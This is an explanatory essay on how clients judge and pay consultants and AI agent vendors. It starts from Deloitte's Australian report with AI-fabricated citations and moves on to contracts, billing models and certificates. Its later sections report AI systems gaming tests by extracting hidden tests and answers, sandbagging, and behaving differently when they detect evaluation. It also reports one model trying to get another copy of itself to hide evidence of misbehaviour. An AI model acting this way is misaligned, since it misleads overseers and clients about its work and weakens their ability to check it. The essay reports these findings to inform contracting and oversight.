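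In December 2024, the department hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting and accounting firms, through the panel. The department wanted an outside opinion on software it no longer fully trusted. CFO Dive puts the original contract value at about $440,000. In a letter that the government released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte said its job was to compare the software's code with the law and policy it was supposed to apply, then deliver a statement of assurance and a final report with options for improvement.

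### The department checked the links

Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the footnotes before accepting Deloitte's final report. On 1 July 2025, they sent Deloitte an initial list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken web links and three about page numbers, according to emails in the department's *Documents Released Under FOI*. Deloitte delivered the final version three days later, and the department published it that month.

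The invented books and articles later reported in the news had no web links, so clicking on links could not have exposed them. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a problem by reading the text. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025; the price is in US dollars) describes how he came across a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of it, and its title was outside her field. An official could have discovered that the book did not exist by searching the publisher's catalogue. Rudge alerted the media, and on 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of suspect references.

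Deloitte had cited that nonexistent book six times in the final report, with page numbers. It had also attributed a second invented book to Crawford and an invented article to another legal scholar, Carolyn Adams.

A few days later the journalist reported that Deloitte's report contained a false quotation from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's earlier scheme for automatically claiming back welfare payments. Deloitte had attributed two sentences on the burden of proof to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but the orders contained neither the sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte had also misspelled the judge's name. The false quotation was more serious than a wrong book title because Deloitte was advising on whether another automated system followed the law.

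Department staff then checked the references one by one. They could not find the sources for more than a dozen footnotes in the final report. Many other references had only small errors, such as a wrong year.

They checked whether each source existed, which is much easier than checking whether it supports the text. In one case, Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a recommendation to build the software from separate modules. The journalist pointed out that the article argues against excessively strict conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because modular software would allow more flexible treatment of individuals. An official can look up a title in a minute, but would have to read the article and know something about the software to judge that reply.

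### How Deloitte explained the errors

Deloitte had used AI in two parts of the project. The department had agreed in advance that Deloitte could analyze the code with a tool based on ChatGPT, which ran on the department's systems. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the Amato case. Deloitte traced the false citations to this later work. The released emails and another set of letters, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, show that Deloitte's account of the errors changed over several weeks.

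| Date in 2025 | Who | Account of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August, afternoon | Deloitte, in a planned press statement | A few titles did not fully match their sources |
| 22 August, evening | Deloitte, to the department | The errors were only in the footnotes and reference list |
| 2 September | Deloitte, to the Department of Finance | AI tools had produced inaccurate citations, and Deloitte had told the department the cause |
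| 8 September | The department, to Deloitte | Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause |
| 26 September | Deloitte, to the department | It had corrected the citations and the court summary, and the findings stood |

Deloitte also changed its account of how staff had checked the AI output. In the September letter to Finance, it said staff had reviewed the output under company policy and corrected some errors but missed others. In an October letter to the department (Deloitte, 2025), Deloitte's chief executive apologized and admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

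The corrected report appeared on the department's website on 3 October. Its methodology section now disclosed the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved. In its letter describing the changes, Deloitte did not mention a similar disclosure about the citations. A reader could therefore easily have concluded that the errors came from using AI to analyze the code.

### Whether the recommendations stood

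Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis and this had not been disclosed. A department spokesman replied that the substance of the review remained and the recommendations had not changed. Tadros and Karp (2025) report both statements in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. The released letters weaken part of Rudge's argument because they show that the department knew about the AI code analysis. But the public did not know, and the letters do not show how accurate the analysis was.

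Deloitte's findings of poor documentation and undetected defects in the system have some outside support, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman had already found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful. The proposed remedies are harder to assess, because Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that reaffirmed them and the correspondence does not mention any outside expert who repeated the work.

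Deloitte proposed to replace all six citations of the invented book with the same real chapter, which Crawford had written with two colleagues. It proposed to replace the invented article on social security with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office and a general article on regulation. The argument stayed the same, so it probably did not depend much on the original sources. The false references are therefore weaker evidence against the recommendations than Rudge suggested, but the footnotes also gave the department less reason to believe the recommendations than it may have thought.

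Deloitte's review did not find every error either. Another corrected version of the report replaced the October one on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

### The refund and the loss of future business

The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment because it had paid for a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid $97,587, about 22 percent of the original contract value. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought the firm should return the whole fee.

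The refund was small compared with the almost $25 million in contracts that Deloitte had won since 2021 from this department alone. According to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article, the Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. The department was also investigating whether the firm had breached the government's supplier code of conduct. The partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) adds that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the approved list.

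These penalties should make a well-known firm careful, but they began only after an outsider had found the errors. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* describes a Senate hearing in which Finance, which runs the list, admitted that it also learned of the problem from the media. If the department had kept the report confidential, as companies usually do with consulting advice, Rudge could not have read it.

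### New rules on disclosing AI use

The government already had optional contract clauses for suppliers that use AI. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* dates them to 17 March 2025, almost three months after Deloitte's engagement began. Under a later plan for the public service, consultants on the panel must declare any AI they intend to use. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the plan also makes them fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

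A department now states on the new forms whether it consents to the use of AI, according to a notice in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174*. If it does, bidders must explain which systems they will use, how, and to what extent. The winning firm may use only the systems the department approves, and must check their output and keep detailed records. Finance's 2026 guide for departments says that banning AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

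In a similar case, Deloitte's Canadian firm admitted that AI had produced false citations in a $1.6 million report on health workers for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Canadian Accountant reports that the province then revised its contract templates. Canada's federal purchasing department now requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

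Such rules make it harder for a firm to hide or excuse its use of AI, and the records would help trace an error once the client suspects one. But the firm still does the checking, and Deloitte's errors got through even though it had already trained its staff to compare AI output with the source material.

A client could also do a quick check by choosing 20 footnotes at random and asking for the passages that support them. If one footnote in ten cites a source that does not exist, roughly the share in Deloitte's final report, the client has about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one. This would test how carefully the consultants worked, but not whether their advice was good.

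### Whether consulting improves results

The strongest evidence that consulting can work comes from an experiment in Indian textile factories, described by Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013). The researchers offered cotton weavers near Mumbai free consulting from a large international firm, and 17 companies took part. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant. At 11 randomly chosen companies, they stayed four more months to help introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock.

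Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the others. Bloom and colleagues estimated the extra profit at roughly US$300,000 a year per plant, while the consulting would have cost about US$250,000 at market prices. The companies that received the extra months were chosen at random, so differences in their earlier management are unlikely to explain the result, though 17 companies is a small sample.

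Both groups received the diagnosis, so the experiment measured the value of help with making changes. Much of what many consulting clients buy is a diagnosis or a written report, and the experiment did not test whether either is useful on its own. The plants were also poorly managed at the start, and their owners had volunteered. When the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still better managed than the others.

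Evidence from English hospitals is less favorable. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (2019), Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied 120 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over four years and found that those that spent more on consultants tended to become less efficient.

The study is weaker evidence about cause than the Indian experiment because nobody randomly assigned consultants to these hospitals. A trust may hire consultants because its finances are already deteriorating, which could make the consultants appear to have caused the decline. Following the same trusts over time helps separate the effect of consulting from lasting differences such as size, but it cannot fully account for a crisis that begins in the same year as the consulting. However, the study covers consulting as public clients actually buy it, including projects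 that a manager commissioned mainly to justify a decision.

The two findings can both be true. Months of practical help may raise output in a disorganized factory, while advice to a complicated hospital may cost more than it saves. Neither study shows how a client could have recognized good advice at the time. Bloom and colleagues could measure the benefit only because they had other plants for comparison, which an ordinary client lacks.

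### Paying consultants for results

A client can try to avoid judging the advice by paying an outcome-based fee, which depends on a measured result. Suppose the retail chain spent $10 million on overtime last year and offers consultants 20 percent of whatever they save in the first year. Overtime falls to $8 million, and the consultants collect $400,000. But a flu outbreak had raised last year's overtime, and it would have fallen to $9 million without any advice. The consultants saved only $1 million, so the chain paid them twice what it intended.

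The client can also prevent good advice from working. If shop managers ignore the new rosters, overtime will not fall and the consultants will earn nothing for a sound plan. Consultants may therefore ask for a guaranteed minimum fee or some control over how the client carries out the plan.

The consultants often also help choose the measure, since they have studied the business and the client hired them for their expertise. They may suggest overtime because they can see it is about to fall anyway. They could also reduce overtime by leaving shelves empty in the evening, which would reduce the chain's sales without affecting their fee. If the fee depends only on the first year, they have little reason to care whether the savings last. Under such a fee, the plants in India would have paid in full for practices they later abandoned.

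The chain could reduce these problems by borrowing from the Indian experiment and introducing the new rosters in 100 randomly chosen shops, leaving the other 100 unchanged for a year. If overtime fell by 20 percent in the first group and 12 percent in the second, the plan would account for about 8 percentage points of the first group's fall. The chain should choose the measure before the consultants begin, include sales as well as overtime, and hold back part of the fee until the second year. It could not run this comparison for a decision that affects the whole company at once, such as a merger.

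Outcome-based fees are also unsuitable for an assurance review like Deloitte's. If the department had paid more for a finding that its system was lawful, Deloitte would have had a reason to overlook faults, while a payment for each fault would have encouraged it to exaggerate them. The department needed a reviewer with no financial interest in the answer, so it had to pay for the work itself and judge the quality some other way.

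## How companies buy AI agent work in 2026

A company that wants AI agents can license them as software or pay a vendor to do a job with them. Under the usual software contract, the vendor runs the program on its own servers and the client pays for access. The vendor promises to keep the program available, and the client is responsible for how its staff use it. This works well for an assistant that drafts a reply for an employee to check, but less well for an agent that sends the reply and refunds the customer before an employee reads it.

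In a legal update published by Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown argues that contracts for AI agents should borrow from those for business process outsourcing, in which a vendor runs a whole function for the client, such as paying invoices or answering customers. The update compares the two kinds of contract. It focuses mainly on ready-made agents, which clients can hardly adjust, and less on tools for building their own.

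| Clause | Usual software contract | Proposed agent contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor supplies | Access to a platform | A set of tasks, done with agents |
| Warranty | Often none | Work of a professional standard, within the agents' authority |
| Service level | Availability, often 99.99% of the time | Results, such as 99% of invoices processed correctly |
| Claims by outsiders | Vendor may cover only intellectual property claims | Vendor also covers claims when agents break the agreed limits |
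| Audit | A standard report for all customers | Client may inspect the agents' decision logs |

A guarantee of 99.99 percent availability limits downtime to about 53 minutes a year, but it doesn't cover whether the agent pays the right invoices. A promise of 99 percent accuracy is more useful. If the retail chain receives 10,000 invoices a month, that promise allows 100 mistakes a month, and someone has to count them. If only the vendor counts them, the chain has to trust the vendor's count, which determines whether the vendor owes it money.

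### The terms of an agent contract

Mayer Brown's *Deal Structuring For Agentic Managed Services* (2026) recommends that the contract describe the function and its results, because the agents will change. In its example of an insurance claims office, agents might at first only register claims and extract data from documents, while people decide every claim. Two years later, agents might decide all claims below a certain value, while people review a sample. The client would be buying the same function throughout, but with much less human checking.

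The contract also defines the agents' authority. The retail chain might let an agent approve refunds up to $50, require it to ask a person about anything larger, and forbid it to change a customer's bank details. Within such limits, Mayer Brown would let the vendor decide how many cases to escalate and how many to sample for review, in return for a lower price and stronger commitments. These decisions determine how closely people watch the agents, so the chain should set a minimum level of human review. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues For Agentic Managed Services* (2026) suggests that the vendor may need approval to reduce human review if the price or quality depends on that review.

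Escalation can also shift liability to the client. Under one exception in the Mondaq update, the vendor would not cover harm from an action that the client's employee had approved. This is fair if the employee had time to consider the case. But it gives the vendor a reason to escalate every doubtful case, and an employee with 400 requests a day will probably approve most of them without reading them.

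The vendor may have to keep records of the agents' decisions, the tools they used, the model version, and every human intervention, so that the client can reconstruct what happened. Few clients of human vendors got this much detail. But reading these records takes expertise, and in a study by the outsourcing adviser ISG that Mayer Brown cites, only 21 percent of enterprises said they had the skills to govern outsourced processes that use AI.

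Clients also need some control over model changes. The same input can produce different outputs, and an agent may behave differently after another company updates its underlying model. Tests before launch therefore give little assurance of how the agent will work months later. The contract can require the vendor to watch for such changes, get approval for major ones and return to an earlier version if necessary. Mayer Brown would generally hold the party that chose the model responsible for the consequences.

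A suspension clause states when the vendor must stop an agent, when the client may cut off its access, and how the work continues in the meantime, which may require people to take over. Queensland Health's managers went live with a bad payroll system partly because they thought they had no alternative, and a client that has dismissed its clerks could end up in the same position. The vendor's promise to keep enough trained staff therefore matters as much as the right to suspend.

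When the contract ends, Mayer Brown wants the vendor to transfer the whole operating model, since the agents alone may be of little use. For the retail chain, this might include the agents' instructions, the escalation rules and a list of known exceptions. ISG's *Outsourcing in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that clients should be able to move their data and connect agents from different vendors. It also recommends agreeing on principles for unforeseen decisions, much as Frydlinger, Hart and Vitasek do in their formal relational contracts.

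All this advice comes from firms that earn money from complicated contracts. Mayer Brown drafts them. ISG helps clients negotiate them and promotes its own pricing method, which ties the price to how independently the agents work. Neither firm reports how clients with such contracts have fared. Their advice is good evidence of what can go wrong in an agent contract, but not of whether these clauses prevent it or how often vendors accept them.

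### Indian vendors and outcome-based fees

There is better evidence that clients are changing how they pay. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, Reuters, 2026) reports that the large Indian vendors increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours. The chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) said that outcome measures now govern about 80 percent of the contracts in its segment for finance, human resources and other business services. An unnamed source said that share has doubled since late 2023.

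In two other deals, the vendor's earnings depend on results. In February 2026, Cognizant agreed to split the savings from an AI and automation project with its client, Daimler Truck. Under a June 2025 contract, HCLTech manages the German utility E.ON's cloud systems without payment for the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. These terms come from people familiar with the deals, and none of the four companies confirmed them.

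The change looks much smaller across the whole industry. *Indian IT Companies Embrace Outcome-Based Pricing Amid AI Revolution* (Malik, 2026) describes a small increase in outcome-based contracts, which still bring in a small part of vendors' revenue. Cognizant signs 45 percent of its business process contracts this way, while Infosys has seen no significant increase. The two reports are compatible because the high percentages cover only business processes, where a vendor can count invoices or payslips, but custom software projects have no such unit to count.

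The label also covers different arrangements. Malik's definition includes paying for actual usage, which measures how much of the service the client consumed, not whether the service helped. TCS itself distinguishes committing to deliver a certain output from committing to an outcome. A vendor that processes 10,000 invoices has delivered an output, but the client may care more about how many suppliers were paid correctly.

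Clients are in a strong position to demand such terms. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized vendor, said clients want the same work for 25 to 30 percent less. The head of Tech Mahindra said some rivals were guaranteeing prices on the assumption that productivity would rise by 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years. If it rises by half as much, those vendors may lose money, which would give them a strong reason to cut whatever the client does not measure. Contracts are also getting shorter, which lets clients leave sooner but gives vendors less guaranteed future business to protect.

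### Paying 99 cents for a resolved request

The software company Intercom publishes a price for its customer service agent, Fin, and detailed rules for when a client must pay it. Intercom normally charges $0.99 per conversation if Fin achieves one of several outcomes, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The main one is a resolution, in which Fin answers the customer's question and the customer then either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges the same for it as for a confirmed one.

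Intercom also charges when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end with a handoff to an employee. It does not charge when a customer asks for a person and Fin passes the conversation on, or when Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge for the resolution.

Suppose customers start 10,000 conversations with the retail chain in a month. In 3,000 of them, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In another 3,000, the customer gets an answer and leaves without comment. A further 1,000 end in a planned handoff. The chain pays $6,930 for these 7,000 outcomes and nothing for the other 3,000 conversations. If 1,000 of the silent customers gave up in frustration, Fin solved only 5,000 problems by itself, at a cost of about $1.39 each.

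The chain cannot tell from the bill how many of the silent customers gave up. The customer knows whether the answer helped, but the chain pays for it. Intercom's own model determines which conversations count, as its competitor My AskAI emphasizes in *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*. Intercom argues in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that clients can look at what Fin resolved and judge the value for themselves, and clients can indeed open every conversation they paid for.

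An agent paid this way could raise its count without helping more people. It could confidently give a wrong answer that the customer believes until a parcel fails to arrive. It could also make an employee harder to reach, so more customers give up. Sher's rules contain a mild case of this, because Intercom still charges if a customer asks for a person, Fin first requests some details and the customer stops replying. Intercom refunds the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a customer who telephones instead would not trigger the refund. None of this is evidence that Intercom inflates its bills, and its free escalations are some evidence that it does not.

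The chain could check the count by randomly sampling 100 assumed resolutions each month and seeing whether those customers called, wrote again or returned the product within a week. It could also ask some of them whether they got help. From this, the chain could estimate the share of silent customers who were helped and use that figure when it next negotiates the price.

### What billing by the token rewards

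Other vendors bill for computing work, commonly by the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that their models read and write. This resembles an hourly contract with a human vendor, except that the client usually cannot see which model did the work, while a human vendor's client can ask to meet the programmers.

Suppose the chain pays $20 per million tokens for a strong model that costs the vendor $12 to run. The vendor can raise its profit from $8 to $18 by secretly using a weaker model that costs $2, and it earns still more if the weaker model writes long answers. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such a substitution is hard to detect from the responses alone.

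Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study what happens if the client instead pays a share of the value of the result. The vendor privately chooses a model and a number of tokens, *x*. More tokens improve the answer, but by less and less:

quality = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the best accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly it gets there. If the client pays a share *α* of the value and each token costs the vendor *c*, the vendor's profit is

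*α* × quality − *cx*

The vendor adds tokens until the cost of one more equals the vendor's share of the improvement it would bring, which happens when *αMk*e^(−*kx*) = *c*. It makes this calculation for each model and picks the more profitable one. Models also use some tokens before they get any answers right, which adds a fixed cost.

Sreenivas and Larson measured *M* and *k* for several small models on mathematics problems and on exam questions from many subjects. For one pair, Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, they assumed the larger model cost four times as much per token. The table applies their formulas to the mathematics results and values a perfect set of answers at 100.

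| Share the client pays | Model the vendor chooses | Accuracy | Value left for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| 36% | Smaller | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | Larger | 71% | 44 |
| 60% | Larger | 75% | 30 |

The vendor switches to a more accurate model when its share of the answers' value reaches about 37 percent. Bargaining the share down from 37 to 36 percent saves the client almost nothing and reduces accuracy by a third. If the client pays 60 percent, the answers are slightly better, but the vendor receives most of their value.

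Sreenivas and Larson then had a simulated vendor learn by trial and error, without knowing the formulas. It switched models at a share of about 41 percent, and most other pairings also came close to the prediction. A simulated client found roughly the best share to offer. Some pairs of models have no switching point. In one pairing the better model was too expensive for the vendor to choose at any share, and in another it was always more profitable. Sreenivas and Larson set the larger model's price themselves, usually at a level that would produce a switch, so the results do not show how common switching points are in real markets.

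The main model also assumes that the client can score every answer correctly at no cost. That is true of mathematics problems with an answer key, but not of a consulting report. A client must be able to score the work to pay a share of its value.

### Inspecting only some of the work

Saig and colleagues assume the opposite, that good checking is expensive. In their setup, the client first gets a cheap, unreliable signal of quality. The contract states which signals trigger a full inspection and what the vendor earns in each case. The vendor knows these rules when it chooses an AI model.

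Saig and colleagues tested this on 805 prompts from a public evaluation of language models. The vendor could use any of three OpenAI models. The cheap signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. A full inspection compared the answer with one from another model and cost as much as a human judge. They assumed that an answer that won was worth $2 to the client.

Under the best contract, the client inspects only short answers. It pays $0.47 for each short answer that wins and $0.03 for each long answer. The vendor then finds it worthwhile to use the most expensive model, and the client gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

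Short answers are inspected because the cheapest of the three models tended to write longer ones than the most expensive. A short answer was therefore a sign that the vendor had used the better model, and the inspection confirmed it. But a real vendor could tell the cheap model to be brief. If more than about 6 percent of its short answers won the comparison, the vendor would earn more from them than from long ones. The analysis leaves this out because the vendor in it chooses only which model to run.

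The second experiment used 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models. The client first ran two tests on the code and could then run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the client run the extra tests if the code had passed both of the first two. When tests were more expensive, the client ran the extra ones only if the code had failed both, presumably because a good model's code rarely fails both. Above a certain cost, it was best not to inspect at all. The best contract is easy to calculate if there are few models or if the two rounds of tests are independent. In the general case, no efficient method can be expected to come close to it.

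The client could also inspect answers at random. Suppose an inspection costs $1 and the client pays $1 for each answer that passes. If it instead inspects one answer in ten and pays $10 for each inspected answer that passes, the vendor earns the same on average from good work, while the client spends only 10 cents per answer on inspection. In theory, it could inspect one answer in a thousand and pay $1,000. Few vendors would accept such uncertain pay, so Saig and colleagues also study contracts in which an inspection can only lower the payment. Random inspection can still save money under these contracts.

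### When the client can leave at any time

These models assume that the client and vendor agree in advance on the amount of work, but many AI services let the client stop at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can make payment by results fail.

Suppose a client wants one difficult bug fixed, pays only for a success and leaves once it has one. The vendor is paid the same whichever model it uses. On a public set of 50 programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much per attempt. At those rates, the vendor would spend nearly three times as much on average to reach the first success with Opus, so it would earn more by using the older model and letting the client wait through more failures.

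The proposed contract pays the vendor a fixed sum when the client leaves if the vendor's record resembles the better model's at least as closely as the cheaper model's. For these two models, that means a success rate of at least 56 percent, or at least six successes in ten tasks. The sum must be large enough to make using the better model worthwhile for the vendor no matter when the client leaves.

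Ten tasks are not much evidence. A vendor that used Opus for all ten would fail this test about a third of the time, and one that used the cheaper model would pass it nearly 40 percent of the time. The client can relax the test to protect honest vendors, but must then offer a larger sum. The client must also know both models' success rates, though Velasevic and colleagues describe a version that needs only an agreed level of quality. It also needs enough bargaining power to set the terms, which a small company buying at list price does not have.

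### Certificates for vendors and agents

A client that cannot test the work or negotiate the contract may look for a certificate instead. Two of the certificates available in 2026 cover different things.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organization manages its AI | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who examines it | A certification body | An auditor for the documents and evidence, and the company behind AIUC-1 for the technical tests |
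| How often | Every three years, with shorter audits each year | Every year, with technical tests each quarter |

Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 look at documents, controls, committees, risk assessments and complaint handling, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard is mainly about an organization's practices and processes, whereas the EU's AI Act targets individual systems. Like a Capability Maturity Model rating, certification can therefore show a client that a vendor is well organized, but not that a given agent does its job well.

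The rules for ISO 42001 certification are stricter than those for the early maturity ratings, which never expired. Each yearly audit takes about a third as long as the first, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. ISO (2025) has also published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, because auditors need specialized knowledge to assess AI.

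AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says an auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organizations. Both firms earn money from these audits. Hostile prompts can reveal whether an attacker could trick an agent into leaking data, but an agent that passes this test may still misread the retail chain's refund policy.

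In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises several objections, some of which also applied to the maturity ratings. He points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

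AIUC's founders reply that lax testing would cost the company money if certified agents caused harm. Nobody had a comparable stake in the maturity ratings. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each claim it pays itself rather than passing on to other insurers.

Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. Otherwise, a vendor that changes its model the day after a test could sell untested work under a valid certificate for up to three months. He cites no study of whether certified agents do better work, and AIUC-1 is too new for a study that follows certificate holders for years, as Gao and Gopal did with Indian vendors. A study could compare certified and uncertified vendors' error rates on the same task. This would be easier than it was for custom software because many agents can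 be given identical work.

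## Which practices carry over to AI agents

The older practices depended on facts about human vendors that clients could mostly take for granted. For example, a vendor's programmers do not all change their habits overnight, and they usually want to keep their jobs. Some of these facts are not true of AI agents, though agents also allow checks that would be far too expensive with people.

### Certificates and model updates

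A maturity certificate describes how an organization works, so it is useful only while the organization stays much the same. That was already doubtful for Indian vendors that hired dozens of developers a week, though their new employees joined teams with established habits. By contrast, a vendor can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight and change how every copy behaves.

The models behind AI agents are replaced often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers used Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, so a yearly certificate issued for the agent in August 2025 would have been three releases out of date by March 2026. The company's usage logs did not record which model each developer was using, so the company could not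 have used them to trace faulty code to a particular model.

Rewriting an agent's instructions may also change its behavior, even if the vendor keeps the same model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats in tests.

If the vendor changes nothing, an agent is in one way more stable than a human team, because it does not resign or get tired. The client can also repeat its tests on the day of an update. Suppose the retail chain keeps 1,000 old payslips with known correct amounts. The old version of the agent gets 10 wrong and the new one only 8, but 6 of those 8 are night-shift payslips that the old version got right. The chain would miss this new fault if it compared only the total number of errors.

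A certificate can still show whether a vendor tests its updates and warns clients about them, but the chain needs to check its own payslips to find out whether an update made the agent worse at payroll.

### Tests that an agent can game

Passing an acceptance test is good evidence about the rest of the work only if the vendor did not build the work to pass that test. Suppose an agent writing the chain's payroll program can open the folder that holds the 500 test cases and their answers. It could write a program that looks up each answer, which would pass every test but fail on the first real payday.

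In June 2026, METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

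METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

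| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same work in each case. A client that checks only whether the tests passed counts every cheating attempt that works as a success. METR could also read the model's reasoning, while an ordinary client may see only the finished code.

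Agents do not always cheat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects, then read their logs and code. The researchers found no significant *reward hacking*, which here means hiding or misrepresenting results to support a better conclusion. The agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. The difference from METR's result may come from the model, since most of these runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It may also come from the task, since a research paper has no hidden test suite for an agent to extract.

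An agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models often noted in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and that they covertly broke rules less often when they did. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which models deliberately did worse on tests than they could have. These were controlled experiments, so they do not show how often any of this happens in paid work.

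METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR wrote its account under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

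The chain can make its tests harder to game by storing the test cases where the agent cannot reach them and by writing some new ones after delivery. Keeping the agent from recognizing a test is more difficult. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think it is becoming less feasible to hide one from a capable model. But payroll tests are easier to disguise than tests of most other work. A clerk can take a roster from last March, change the names and dates, and put it among this month's rosters. Because the test is ordinary work, the agent has little to recognize it by.

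### Who loses when an agent does bad work

In relationship contracting, a vendor does careful work because it would otherwise lose future business. An AI agent earns nothing from the chain's next order, so the chain's threat to leave has to influence the company that sells the agent. That company would lose the business, and it chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides how much of the output to check.

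A human vendor usually knows when it has cut corners, but a company that sells agents may not know that its agent did, because nobody there read the work. Repeat business gives the company a reason to look for faults but does not make them easier to find.

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did poor work that the threat of losing business would not have prevented. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 budget for model use unspent, even though their own reviews still rated the papers below the standard for publication. Kirgis and colleagues, who had already encouraged the agents to use the rest of the budget, blame a poor grasp of time and money. A human contractor who stopped early might instead be saving effort. Tomašev and colleagues similarly think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They attribute the trouble to goals that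 developers specified badly or that an agent can satisfy through a loophole.

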